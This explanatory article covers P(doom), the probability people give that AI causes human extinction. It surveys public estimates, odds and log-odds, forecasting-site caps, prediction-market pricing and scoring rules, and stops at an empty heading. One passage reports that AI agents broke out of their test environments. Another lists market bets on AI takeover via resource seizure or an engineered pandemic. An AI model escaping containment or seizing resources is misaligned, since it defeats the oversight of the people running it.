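# Bounded and capped probability estimates of AI doom

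## What P(doom) measures, and how percentages, odds and log-odds express it

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term borrows the mathematical notation P(X), meaning the probability of X, and began as slang among people who discussed AI risk online. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and interviewers now regularly ask AI researchers and executives for their estimates. The answers range from below one in a million, which some forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), to above 99.9 percent.

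P(doom) estimates must lie between 0 and 100 percent, and often within a narrower range. Some forecasting sites reject values close to either end. Survey answers and market prices move in steps, so they can't record a probability smaller than the smallest step. These limits don't matter much for an estimate of 20 percent. But if a site accepts nothing below 0.1 percent, someone who believes the chance is one in a million has to enter a number a thousand times too high, and that number then appears in averages and headlines.

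A P(doom) is a degree of belief. Nobody can count how often AI has ended humanity in comparable worlds, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) concedes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Still, someone who says "5 percent" is making a fairly definite claim that doom is as likely as drawing a black ball, blindfolded, from an urn of 5 black balls and 95 white ones. Other people can disagree with that claim even if it came from gut feeling.

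### Event, deadline and conditions

Two people who both give a P(doom) of "5 percent" may have different events in mind. "Doom" can mean that every human dies, that civilization collapses, or that humans survive but lose control of their future. The deadline can be ten years away, a hundred years away, or unspecified. Some estimates are conditional on somebody building a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human), while others include the chance that nobody does.

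Three versions of the question differ in the outcome they describe and the time limit they set. The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, used the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some respondents got a version with a hundred-year limit and others got one without a limit. Every respondent also got a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes", which mentioned extinction only as an example. The medians were 5 or 10 percent. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI will "destroy all human civilization". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman settled on a hundred years. The narrowest version comes from an Anthropic safety researcher,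 who in September 2026 gave a probability of more than 10 percent for the death of all humans within ten years. The estimate made the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

In the same conversation, Yampolskiy described a future that is a good test of these wordings, in which AI systems keep humans safe and alive but make all the decisions, so that people live "like animals in a zoo". A respondent who expects this future should give a high probability on the AI Impacts question, which counts permanent disempowerment, but a low probability that all humans will die. It is unclear how they should answer Fridman's question.

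If every case of event A is also a case of event B, A cannot be more probable than B. So extinction cannot be more probable than "extinction or disempowerment", and doom by 2040 cannot be more probable than doom by 2100. AI Impacts relies on this rule when it argues that a 5 percent chance within a hundred years implies at least a 5 percent chance for all time.

Conditions take a little more arithmetic. Write S for "somebody builds superintelligence before the deadline". Then

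P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom if S) + P(not S) × P(doom if not S).

Suppose a person thinks doom is 99 percent likely if S happens, thinks AI cannot cause doom otherwise, and gives S a 10 percent chance. Their overall P(doom) is 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9 percent. They would look like a moderate on a list of P(doom) figures, even though they could fully agree with the most pessimistic researchers about what superintelligence would do.

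One person's estimate can vary widely with the deadline and the condition attached to it. In the interview *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Shapira splits the problem into whether AI can kill humanity and whether, if it can, it will. Helps, a science educator, puts the second part at about 95 percent, and his overall figure is 70 percent by 2100 but only 5 percent by 2040. Any of these three figures could accurately be reported as his estimate. If his overall figure is the product of the two parts, he gives AI about a 74 percent chance of acquiring the ability by 2100 (0.70 / 0.95) and about 5 percent by 2040. His low figure for 2040 would then come almost entirely from doubting that AI will have the ability by that date.

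### The public range

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and has since founded AMI Labs, is near the bottom of the range. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments on poor oversight and bad system design, and calls them preventable. He gave Forlini no percentage. Axios reports that he called any estimate a wild guess, then said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To get a number from that comparison, a reader would first have to choose a probability for nuclear war.

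In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, tells the television host to stop worrying about human extinction by 2030. That commits him to a very low probability of AI killing everyone by then, but not to any estimate for 2100 or for lesser catastrophes. He does think AI carries many real risks.

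Several of the best-known figures are in the tens of percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which also puts Elon Musk's estimate at up to 20 percent. The outcome Amodei described is vaguer than extinction, so the five-point gap may not reflect a disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize, recently said 10 to 20 percent, and added that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yet If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him in 2024 putting the existential risk at "more than 50 percent". Hinton's two estimates measure slightly different things, because the higher one was his own impression and the lower range also allows for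 other people's views.

Yampolskiy is at the other end, and the number attributed to him varies by source. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, from June 2026, and Business Insider's 2024 report on the Fridman interview both give 99.9 percent. In that interview, however, it was Fridman who introduced his guest with "99.99 and many more nines", and Yampolskiy answered the opening question with an analogy to perpetual motion. The highest of these reported figures is in TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*.

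Yampolskiy's latest explanation makes the variation less puzzling. On The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast recorded on 1 September, the host asked whether he had changed his 99 percent estimate. He replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He said that people asked for their odds of building a perpetual motion machine will say zero, and that the nines are "a general statement" and do not each correspond to some property of a model. The figure is also conditional on somebody building general superintelligence, which he claims humans will not control. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, however, one of his reasons for stopping short of 100 percent was the chance that humanity sensibly declines to build it, which makes that figure unconditional. He thinks that chance is tiny, so his conditional and unconditional estimates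 are nearly the same, but most people's would not be.

He also jokingly told Digital Disruption to "keep adding nines", because he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own. Humanity has to escape every threat to survive, so if the threats are independent, the chances of surviving each one multiply. Raising 99.99 percent to 99.999 percent means cutting the chance of survival by a factor of ten, so a new independent reason would need to carry a 90 percent chance of killing everyone by itself. A reason with a 10 percent chance would raise his estimate only to 99.991 percent. Most arguments for doom share assumptions, such as the feasibility of superintelligence, so few of them are independent.

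### Why probability stops at 0 and 1

Doom either happens or it does not, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Neither can be negative, because an event can't happen in fewer than zero of the possible cases. Neither can exceed 1, because the other would then be negative. This bound follows from the rules of probability alone and doesn't depend on anything about AI or on how much confidence is justified. It allows probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

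Because percentages are bounded, they are awkward to use near 0% and 100%, where very different beliefs have nearly the same value. Odds and log-odds express the same beliefs but spread them further apart.

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. With p for the probability,

odds = p / (1 − p), and back again, p = odds / (1 + odds).

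A probability of 5 percent gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. Odds have a lower limit of 0 but no upper limit, because the denominator, 1 − p, approaches 0 as p approaches 1. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so converting to odds alone does not spread out the estimates crowded near 0.

The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ), and back again, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

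The log-odds scale has no end in either direction. An even chance is at 0, probabilities below 50% have negative values, and those above 50% have positive values. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 would lie at minus and plus infinity, so neither is on the scale.

| Probability | Odds of doom | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
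| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +6.91 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | +13.82 |

The table is symmetrical because being 99 percent sure of doom is the same as being 1 percent sure of survival. Adding 2.30 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by ten.

If Anna moves from 0.1 to 1 percent, her log-odds rise by 2.31, from −6.91 to −4.60. If Ben moves from 1 to 9 percent, his log-odds rise by 2.28, from −4.60 to −2.31, which is practically the same step. On a percentage axis one metre long, however, Anna moves 9 millimetres and Ben moves 80. The stretch from one in a million to 0.1 percent is about three times Anna's step in log-odds, but it takes up less than a millimetre of that axis.

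It would be fair to object that this is a trick of the axis, and that Ben really has changed his mind more. The case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if doom is coming / probability of the evidence if it is not).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence moves everybody the same distance in log-odds, wherever they started. Suppose some discovery is ten times as likely in a world heading for doom as in a world that is not. It should take a person from 0.1 percent to 0.99 percent, from 1 percent to 9.2 percent, or from 50 percent to 90.9 percent. Anna and Ben have each responded to about the same strength of evidence. (The same rule shows that no finite amount of evidence can carry anyone all the way to 0 or 1, which is one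 reason some people never state either.)

Percentages remain the right scale for other purposes, such as calculating expected deaths. That calculation multiplies the death toll by its probability, so Ben's 8 percentage points count for about nine times as much as Anna's 0.9.

Log-odds also change how far apart public estimates appear. Amodei's 25 percent and Musk's 20 percent differ by 0.29 in log-odds. Helps's two estimates, 5 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2100, differ by 3.79, so changing the deadline moves his estimate thirteen times as far as the gap between Amodei's and Musk's. Yampolskiy's 99.9 and 99.999999 percent differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but their log-odds are 6.91 and 18.42, a gap as wide as the one between an even chance and 1 in 100,000. Anyone who puts the longer figure into a formula is treating a manner of speaking as an enormous body of evidence,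 which Yampolskiy has said the nines do not measure.

### Four limits that look alike

A person who puts the probability of AI doom at one in a million may be recorded as estimating 0, 0.1 percent or 1 percent, depending on how the estimate was rounded or the lowest value allowed.

- The *bound* is the mathematical limit, which rules out anything below 0 or above 1 and nothing in between.
- A *cap* is a platform's rule that narrows the range further, such as the 0.1 to 99.9 percent that the forecasting site Metaculus accepts.
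- The *smallest step* is the finest difference an answer box or a price can record, so that a box for whole percentages has no entry between 0 and 1.
- A *personal refusal* is a forecaster's own decision to go no further, as when Yampolskiy's interviewer pressed him on why he did not say 100 percent and he answered "I could be wrong".

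## Which numbers forecasting sites and markets accept, and why

People can publicly record a P(doom) on a forecasting site or a prediction market. On a forecasting site, such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, they enter a probability and later receive a score for it. On a prediction market, such as Polymarket, Kalshi or Manifold, they trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and onlookers read the share price as a probability. Forecasting sites limit the numbers directly by refusing some entries. A market's limits are harder to see because the price moves in steps and also depends on interest rates, fees and whether the winners can collect.

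### What a forecaster can enter

On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, Metaculus asks for "a number between 0.1% and 99.9%". Someone who shares Yampolskiy's higher estimate of AI doom can enter at most 99.9 percent.

Metaculus probably limits binary forecasts to 0.1–99.9 percent because of how it scores them. Its scores build on the log score, which would be minus infinity for anyone who put 0 percent on something that then happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, binary scores can in theory be infinitely negative, but the limit keeps the worst possible "Baseline" score at −897, on a scale where a forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The FAQ describes this effect, but that Metaculus introduced the limit to achieve it is an inference. For numeric questions, the FAQ explicitly says that Metaculus adds a small amount to every part of a forecast because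 this "prevents extreme log scores".

A site can avoid an infinite log score by refusing only forecasts of exactly 0 and 100 percent. A floor of 0.01 or 0.5 percent would work as well as 0.1, so the log score can't explain the exact number. The same difficulty comes up in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which analyses forecasts from Good Judgment Open. A log score would have required adjusting every forecast of exactly 0 or 1, and according to a footnote, "it is difficult to justify one choice over another". The study used the Brier score instead.

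The same footnote describes forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 as "not uncommon in the data", which is good evidence that Good Judgment Open accepted them at the time. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) also describes the site's yes-or-no questions as asking for a probability from 0 to 100 percent. This is weaker evidence, because the paper describes Metaculus in the same words, and Metaculus accepts neither 0 nor 100 percent. Good Judgment Open can probably accept 0 because it uses the Brier score, which gives even a completely wrong forecast a finite penalty, though this too is an inference from the scoring.

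A site that accepts 0 is not necessarily better at recording small probabilities. If a forecaster rounds one in a million down to 0, the site's data will show them as certain, and 0 has no finite log-odds. A forecaster may also enter 0 without believing it. The simulated tournaments in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* include forecasters who change their answer on the question closest to 50 percent to either 0 or 100 percent at random. This makes sense for people who care more about coming first than about being accurate.

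### When Metaculus allowed decimals

Metaculus users probably had to stay between 1 and 99 percent until 2023. The current range dates from a notice posted on the site on 26 January 2023, *Predict 0.1%—99.9% With Decimal Forecasting* (christian, 2023). The title suggests that users could previously enter only whole percentages. If the site also refused 0 and 100, as it had good reason to do under the log score, the lowest and highest possible entries were 1 and 99.

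Older data fit this reading. *Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), a correction to a database of forecasts, records the answers to a Metaculus question on whether any humans will be alive on 1 January 2100. On 3 July 2019, the median probability of extinction was 1 percent and the mean was 8 percent. If the site had a floor of 1 percent, that median would mean that at least half the forecasters gave the lowest probability allowed. If exactly half did, the other half averaged 15 percent. But the median could also be 1 percent because forecasters believed that was the right probability, so these figures don't prove that the floor existed.

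Anthony kept a list of site changes in *Platform update thread* until November 2020, and it includes no change to the limits on yes-or-no questions. The rule at the end of 2019 therefore probably still applied a year later, so the most likely date for the change is that of the 2023 notice.

The change lowered the floor from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, or from −4.60 to −6.91 in log-odds. Some of the forecasters who had entered 1 percent because the site accepted nothing lower could now give their real estimate. Others, whose estimates were below even 0.1 percent, would have moved to the new floor. A drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent between Metaculus forecasts from 2022 and 2024 may therefore reflect only the new rule.

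### Getting below the floor

Some Metaculus figures are lower than any user could enter. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists the site's forecasters' September 2023 estimates for several threats to humanity by 2100. In these estimates, a "catastrophe" kills at least 10 percent of people within five years, and "near extinction" is a catastrophe that reduces the population by at least 95 percent within 25 years.

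| Cause | Near extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.39% | 6.16% |
| Nuclear war | 0.06% | 2.86% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.07% | 1.52% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The last three numbers on near extinction are all below 0.1 percent. They come from a calculation that gives more weight to forecasters with better track records and, according to one comment, also corrects for their past errors. The results could fall below the floor because it applied only to the numbers people entered.

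An individual forecaster can also get below the floor by splitting a question in two. Metaculus offers what it calls conditional pairs. In Metaculus' own example, the "parent" question is whether it will rain today, and forecasters say how likely rain is tomorrow if the answer is yes and if it is no. Suppose the parent question were whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the follow-up were whether that catastrophe will lead to extinction. A forecaster could enter 0.1 percent for each, and the product is

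0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This only works if each probability is at least 0.1 percent. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance, and extinction a 0.01 percent chance if one occurs, also arrives at one in a million but cannot enter the 0.01 percent. A reader who looks at only one of the two questions will still see a figure of 0.1 percent or more.

### Price steps

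On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares for real money. A "Yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens by the deadline, and a "No" share pays one dollar if it doesn't. A Yes and a No together always pay one dollar, so when Yes costs 5 cents, No costs about 95, and people read the Yes price as a 5 percent chance that the event will happen.

If such a market trades in whole cents, nobody can offer less than 1 cent for a Yes share. A trader who thinks the chance of doom is one in a million values that share at a ten-thousandth of a cent. If every trader agrees, nobody will buy Yes, and the displayed price may come from a trade made weeks earlier. If the market trades in tenths of a cent, the lowest price is 0.1 cents, equivalent to Metaculus's floor of 0.1%.

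| Where | Lowest and highest value | What sets them | How a belief of one in a million appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, yes-or-no question | 0.1% and 99.9% | Cap | 0.1% |
| Metaculus before 2023 (inferred) | 1% and 99% | Cap and whole-number steps | 1% |
| Good Judgment Open (data to 2020) | 0% and 100% | Bound | 0%, after rounding |
| Dollar market in whole cents | 1 and 99 cents | Smallest step | 1 cent, or no trade |
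| Dollar market in tenths of a cent | 0.1 and 99.9 cents | Smallest step | 0.1 cents, or no trade |

### The cost of waiting

Even if a market had infinitely fine steps, its price could be a long way from what traders believe. Suppose a market asks whether AI will cause human extinction within ten years, and suppose almost everyone is certain that it won't. To them a No share is a guaranteed dollar in ten years. But a savings account that pays 4 percent a year will also produce a dollar in ten years, from a deposit of

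$1 / 1.04^10 = $0.676.

So traders have no reason to pay more than about 68 cents for No. If a few enthusiasts push Yes up to 30 cents, anyone who wants to correct the price has to buy No at 70 cents, which will earn less than the savings account even though it carries no risk. Traders will sensibly leave the price alone, so onlookers will see a 30 percent chance of extinction in a market where almost everybody considers it impossible.

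Interest removes the reward for correcting any Yes price between 0 and 32 cents, but it does not force the price up to 32 cents. Without enthusiasts to push it up, the price may well stay near 0. An onlooker who sees a price of 20 cents can't tell whether traders are worried or just see no point in correcting the price.

The problem gets worse with distant deadlines. For a trader who puts the probability of doom at p, and who ignores for now the question of who collects, the highest sensible price for a No share is

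(1 − p) / (1 + interest rate)^years.

With p at 0 and interest at 4 percent, this gives the following prices:

| Years to the deadline | Highest sensible price for No | Yes prices that nobody is paid to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2 cents | up to 3.8 cents |
| 5 | 82.2 cents | up to 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 67.6 cents | up to 32.4 cents |
| 25 | 37.5 cents | up to 62.5 cents |
| 74 (the year 2100) | 5.5 cents | up to 94.5 cents |

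This gap soon becomes larger than a small probability. Waiting costs 0.1 percent of a dollar after a little over nine days and 1 percent after about three months, so a market that runs for a year gives traders almost no reason to distinguish a 0.1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk.

Traders who buy No at 70 cents can sell before the deadline if the price improves, but later buyers will also discount the payout for the time left. With five years left, a guaranteed dollar is worth 82 cents. Someone who paid 68 cents at the start and sells at that price has earned 4 percent a year, and someone who paid 70 has earned less. A trader who plans to sell early at a profit is betting that the enthusiasts will lose interest.

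An exchange can solve much of this problem by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up in shares. If it pays the same 4 percent as savings accounts, traders lose nothing by waiting. If it pays 3 percent, they lose about 9 cents on the dollar over ten years, since (1.03 / 1.04)^10 is 0.908. Traders would also have to trust the exchange to stay in business and keep paying that rate for all ten years.

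Fees matter most at extreme prices, where the possible gain is small. A trader who buys No at 99 cents can make at most 1 cent per share. A flat fee of half a cent per share takes half of that, and a 1-cent fee takes all of it. On a winning share bought at 50 cents, a 1-cent fee takes only a fiftieth of the profit. A fee charged as a percentage of winnings affects trades at extreme prices much less, because it shrinks with the gain.

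Together, these costs give traders almost no reason to correct a slightly high price. Suppose Yes is at 1 cent with ten years to go, and a trader believes the true chance is one in a million, so that by their estimate the price is ten thousand times too high. Buying No at 99 cents would earn them only 0.1 percent a year before fees, while the savings account would turn the same 99 cents into $1.47 over the ten years.

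### Nobody collects after extinction

Waiting costs and fees can keep the price of a Yes share too high. When the event is human extinction, there is also downward pressure on the price, because a Yes share pays a dollar only if everyone is dead, which makes the dollar worthless to its holder. Even a trader who considers extinction 90 percent likely has no reason to buy a share unless they hope to sell it first.

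No shares don't reveal the trader's belief either. Take a pessimist with a P(doom) of 90 percent over ten years, who is choosing between a No share and the savings account. The No share gives them a dollar if humanity survives and nothing useful if it doesn't. A deposit of 67.6 cents does exactly the same. With p for the probability of doom, a No share is worth

((1 − p) × $1) / ((1 − p) × 1.48) = $0.676

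of savings today, and p cancels out. The pessimist and a complete sceptic should both pay up to 68 cents for No and nothing for Yes. The price of a pure extinction market therefore can't tell them apart, whatever the smallest step is.

This argument applies only if everyone dies. If a market also pays out for a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity, most people would survive and could collect if the exchange and the currency survived too. Onlookers could then learn something from the price about lesser catastrophes, but not much about the chance that everyone dies.

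The problem is most obvious in markets about how the world would end. *AI Doom Markets*, a forum post, presents some of these on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana. In one market, traders bet on the question "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" When the post appeared, the leading answer was a slow takeover of resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. In another, they bet on which organisation would be responsible. The correct answers could only become clear after everyone was dead, when no trader could be paid. These markets may still be a fun way to collect opinions, but the prospect of profit doesn't make their prices more accurate.

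A pessimist who wants to bet on doom could take the money up front. A sceptic might pay them $100 today in return for $200 in ten years if humanity is still around. Ignoring interest, the bet appeals to a pessimist who puts doom above 50 percent. But a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4 percent would owe only $148 for the same $100, and the bank couldn't collect after extinction either. So refusing the bet doesn't show that someone's P(doom) is low.

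### Points have the same flaw

Metaculus is not a market, and its users don't tie up money to make a forecast. They do earn points, though, and dead people have no more use for points than for dollars. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction by some deadline at 20 percent. On the Baseline scale, they can compare an honest answer with the lowest one that the site accepts:

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not | Average, using the 20% belief |
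|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | −99 |

The honest forecast scores far better on average. But if the forecaster only cares about scores they will live to see, the last two columns don't matter, because the large penalty that normally discourages overconfidence would come after everyone was dead. Entering 0.1 percent then earns 32 more points than the honest forecast.

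*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reproduces a comment from Metaculus's question on extinction by 2100, in which a user recommends the lowest possible probability as the "optimal strategy" but calls this a "pseudo humorous comment". The person who quoted it feared that some forecasters take such advice seriously, and warned readers not to trust the site's long-term forecasts too much.

Another commenter replied that the strategy makes no sense for a question about 2100, because the points will almost certainly be worthless by then. They estimated a 6 percent chance that Metaculus will still exist, a 1 percent chance that the user will be alive and a 15 percent chance that the user would still care. The product is about one in 10,000, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. (Another reader thought that survival was somewhat more likely than that.) The same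 commenter admitted that the argument for cheating has some force when the deadline is closer, because it is much easier to care about a leaderboard in 2030.

Some evidence suggests that not all forecasters have moved to the lowest probability allowed. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the weighted estimate of near extinction from AI rose from 1.56 to 3.39 percent, while the estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear war stayed the same. Forecasters who only wanted points would have had no reason to raise their AI forecasts. But a few dishonest answers could still be lowering the estimate, and the rise doesn't show how many there are.

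### When the answer is itself a percentage

Forecasters can avoid both the wait and the problem of collecting winnings by asking what probability people will assign five years from now to AI causing extinction by 2100, rather than whether it will happen. Someone can then check the answer in five years, provided humanity survives that long. However, this question measures future opinion, which may be wrong.

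For Manifold's market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, the creator promised to average all sound surveys from that year, weighted by number of respondents, and to count only those that asked specifically about extinction caused by AI. No other surveys had turned up by January 2026, so the creator proposed using their own survey from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Its 21 respondents had a mean P(doom) of 18.7 percent and a median of 10 percent.

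The market's page displayed a "19% chance", which is misleading because the number is a forecast of the survey result, not the probability of an event. If the market resolves to 18.7 percent, each Yes share pays 0.187 mana and each No share pays 0.813.

The choice of average mattered more to the traders than any limit on the numbers. The creator had forgotten to say whether "average" meant the mean or the median, and later settled on the mean. With the median, each Yes share would have paid 0.10 mana, a little over half of what it paid with the mean.

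A market like this also offers traders little profit for being right. Suppose the price is 15 percent, and a trader correctly expects 10 percent. They can buy No at 0.85 mana and receive 0.90, a gain of 6 percent. A commenter on a similar Manifold market, *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, suggested dividing the answers into five bins, from 0–10 percent up to 41 percent and above, so that only the correct bin would pay out. A trader who bought that bin at 0.30 mana would more than triple their stake.

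However, bins have the same smallest-step problem. Another commenter on the same market reported an informal poll, with bins 20 percentage points wide, of people interested in AI safety at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. They counted each of the 58 responses as the midpoint of its bin, which gave an average P(doom) of 32 percent. About half the respondents chose 0–20 percent and were counted as 10 percent, but the commenter suspected that most of them meant something close to 0. If all of them did, the true average was nearer 27 percent.

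### Ranges and axes

On Metaculus's numeric questions, forecasters draw a curve over a range of possible answers, making it higher where they think the answer is more likely to be. The question writer chooses the range, and each end can be open or closed.

Forecasters can't assign any probability to answers beyond a closed end of a question's range. Metaculus recommends closing an end when no answer beyond it is possible, and gives the example of a candidate's share of the vote, with a range from 0 to 100. If the range were only 30 to 70, both ends should be open, because the candidate could get 25 percent. An average P(doom) also can't be below 0 or above 100 percent, so both ends of a 0–100 range should be closed. These ends are bounds rather than caps because closing them excludes no possible answer. If the question writer chose a range of 0 to 40 instead, the upper end should be open.

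When an answer falls beyond an open end, Metaculus records which side of the limit it was on but not how far away. Statisticians call this a censored value. For example, one question about US inflation had an upper limit of 6.5 percent and resolved as "> 6.5". *Numerical question updates*, the Metaculus notice that introduced open ends, gives the example of a question about supersonic transport, where any date after 2030 earns the same points and can count as "never".

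A range that includes 0 and 100 percent still has a problem near its ends, because a linear axis squeezes all answers below 1 percent into the first hundredth of its width.

The way Metaculus limits the curve makes this more than a problem of display. If a completely flat curve has a height of 1, no part of a forecast can be higher than about 35 or lower than 0.01. The first hundredth of the axis can therefore hold at most

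35 × 0.01 = 0.35,

or 35 percent of the forecast. Someone who is sure that a group's average P(doom) will be below 1 percent has to place about two thirds of their forecast above it. To fit the whole forecast in, they need a stretch at least 2.9 percentage points wide (100 / 35). The limit used to be stricter, since in April 2020 Metaculus began to allow curves three times as narrow as before.

This hardly matters for AI researchers, whose average answers in surveys have been between 5 and 20 percent, but it matters a lot for a group whose average may be a fraction of 1 percent. The question writer can help by choosing a range of 0 to 10 percent with an open upper end. The narrowest possible forecast is then about 0.3 percentage points wide, and answers below 1 percent take up a tenth of the axis.

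A logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, would give small answers even more room. An axis from 0.0001 percent (one in a million) to 100 percent covers six tenfold steps, four of them below 1 percent, so answers below 1 percent would get two thirds of the width. But a logarithmic axis can't start at 0, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. The question writer has to pick a lowest value and leave that end open for smaller answers.

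It also doesn't separate very high estimates like Yampolskiy's, since everything from 99 to 100 percent would share less than a thousandth of the width. A log-odds axis gives very low and very high estimates equal space. If it ran from one in a million to 99.9999 percent, a third of it would cover estimates below 1 percent and another third would cover those above 99 percent. Both ends would have to be open, because 0 and 100 percent are infinitely far away on this scale.

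## How scoring rules treat forecasts near 0 and 100 percent

Once a question has an answer, a forecasting site scores everyone who forecast it. The scoring formula determines whether forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, and how much they lose by being confident and wrong.

The most obvious scoring formula, which awards people the probability they gave to the correct outcome, rewards forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who gives a six its true chance, about 17 percent, expects an average score of 0.72. Entering 5 percent raises the expected score to 0.80, and entering 0 percent raises it to 0.83. Under this formula, the best entry is 0 percent for any belief below 50 percent and 100 percent for any belief above it, so a forecaster with a P(doom) of 20 percent would get the best expected score by entering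 0 percent.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters expect their best score when they enter what they really believe. The log score and the Brier score are both proper. With p for the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened,

log score = ln(p)

Brier score = (1 − p)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 under either rule. Log scores get worse by falling below 0, and Brier scores get worse by rising towards 1. (Some authors double the Brier score, so that the worst value is 2.)

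To see why the Brier score is proper, write b for what a forecaster believes and f for what they enter. Their expected score is

b(1 − f)² + (1 − b)f² = (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best choice is f = b, and any other entry costs (f − b)². The expected log score is b ln(f) + (1 − b) ln(1 − f), and its slope is

(b − f) / (f(1 − f)).

The slope is positive when the forecast f is below the true belief b and negative when f is above b, so the expected score is highest when f equals b.

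### The price of a confident mistake

Metaculus's Baseline score, which gives 0 to a forecast of 50 percent and 100 to a perfect one, is a rescaled log score:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

Halving p costs 100 points, and dividing it by ten costs 332.

| Probability given to what happened | Log score | Baseline score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.001 | +99.9 | 0.000001 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
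| 1% | −4.61 | −564 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −897 | 0.998 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | −13.82 | −1,893 | 0.999998 |
| 0% | minus infinity | minus infinity | 1 |

If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 1 percent toward 0 hardly changes the Brier score, but the log score worsens without limit. Raising the minimum forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent would change the worst possible Baseline score from −897 to −564.

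A site that adds up log scores needs some limit to keep the totals finite. Metaculus ranks the entrants in a tournament by their total Peer score, which is 100 times the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. If the site accepted forecasts of 0 percent and one entrant gave 0 percent to something that then happened, that entrant's total would be minus infinity, however well they did on other questions. Everyone else who answered the question would have a total of plus infinity, because they beat that entrant by an infinite margin. If two entrants made the same mistake, their scores would involve subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined. With the cap, Peer scores stay between −691 and +691, so the site can rank entrants.

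The penalty is still heavy. The average Baseline score across all questions resolved up to November 2023 was +13, so a single score of −897 cancels out 69 average scores. The penalty at one in a million would cancel out 146.

These are scores for a forecast at one moment. Metaculus averages the score over a question's planned life and counts every day after an early resolution as 0. If a question about an AI catastrophe ran from 2025 to 2100 and the catastrophe happened in 2040, a forecaster who had entered 0.1 percent throughout would get −897 for the first fifth of the period and 0 for the rest, an average of −179. Without this rule, forecasters could gain by entering a high probability early and lowering it later, because such a question can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

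Some forecasters set themselves a tighter cap than the site does. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research on forecasting bots, reports that 38 percent of the prize-winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament kept their forecasts between a chosen minimum and maximum. Among the winners, bots with such a cap tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). The bots' makers reported their use of caps in a survey, and good makers may do many other things right, so the correlation doesn't show that capping caused the higher scores. But the synthesis plausibly suggests that caps help because one near-certain forecast based on a misread question or stale news story can wipe out a season's gains.

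A cap of this kind can be honest. Suppose a bot misreads one question in a hundred, and is right only half the time when it does. However certain an answer looks, there is at least a 0.5 percent chance that it is wrong, so the bot should go no higher than 99.5 percent. The same applies to people. Anyone who gives doom one chance in a million is also claiming that the chance of a serious mistake in their own reasoning, multiplied by the chance of doom if they have made one, is below one in a million.

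### What an entry at the floor means

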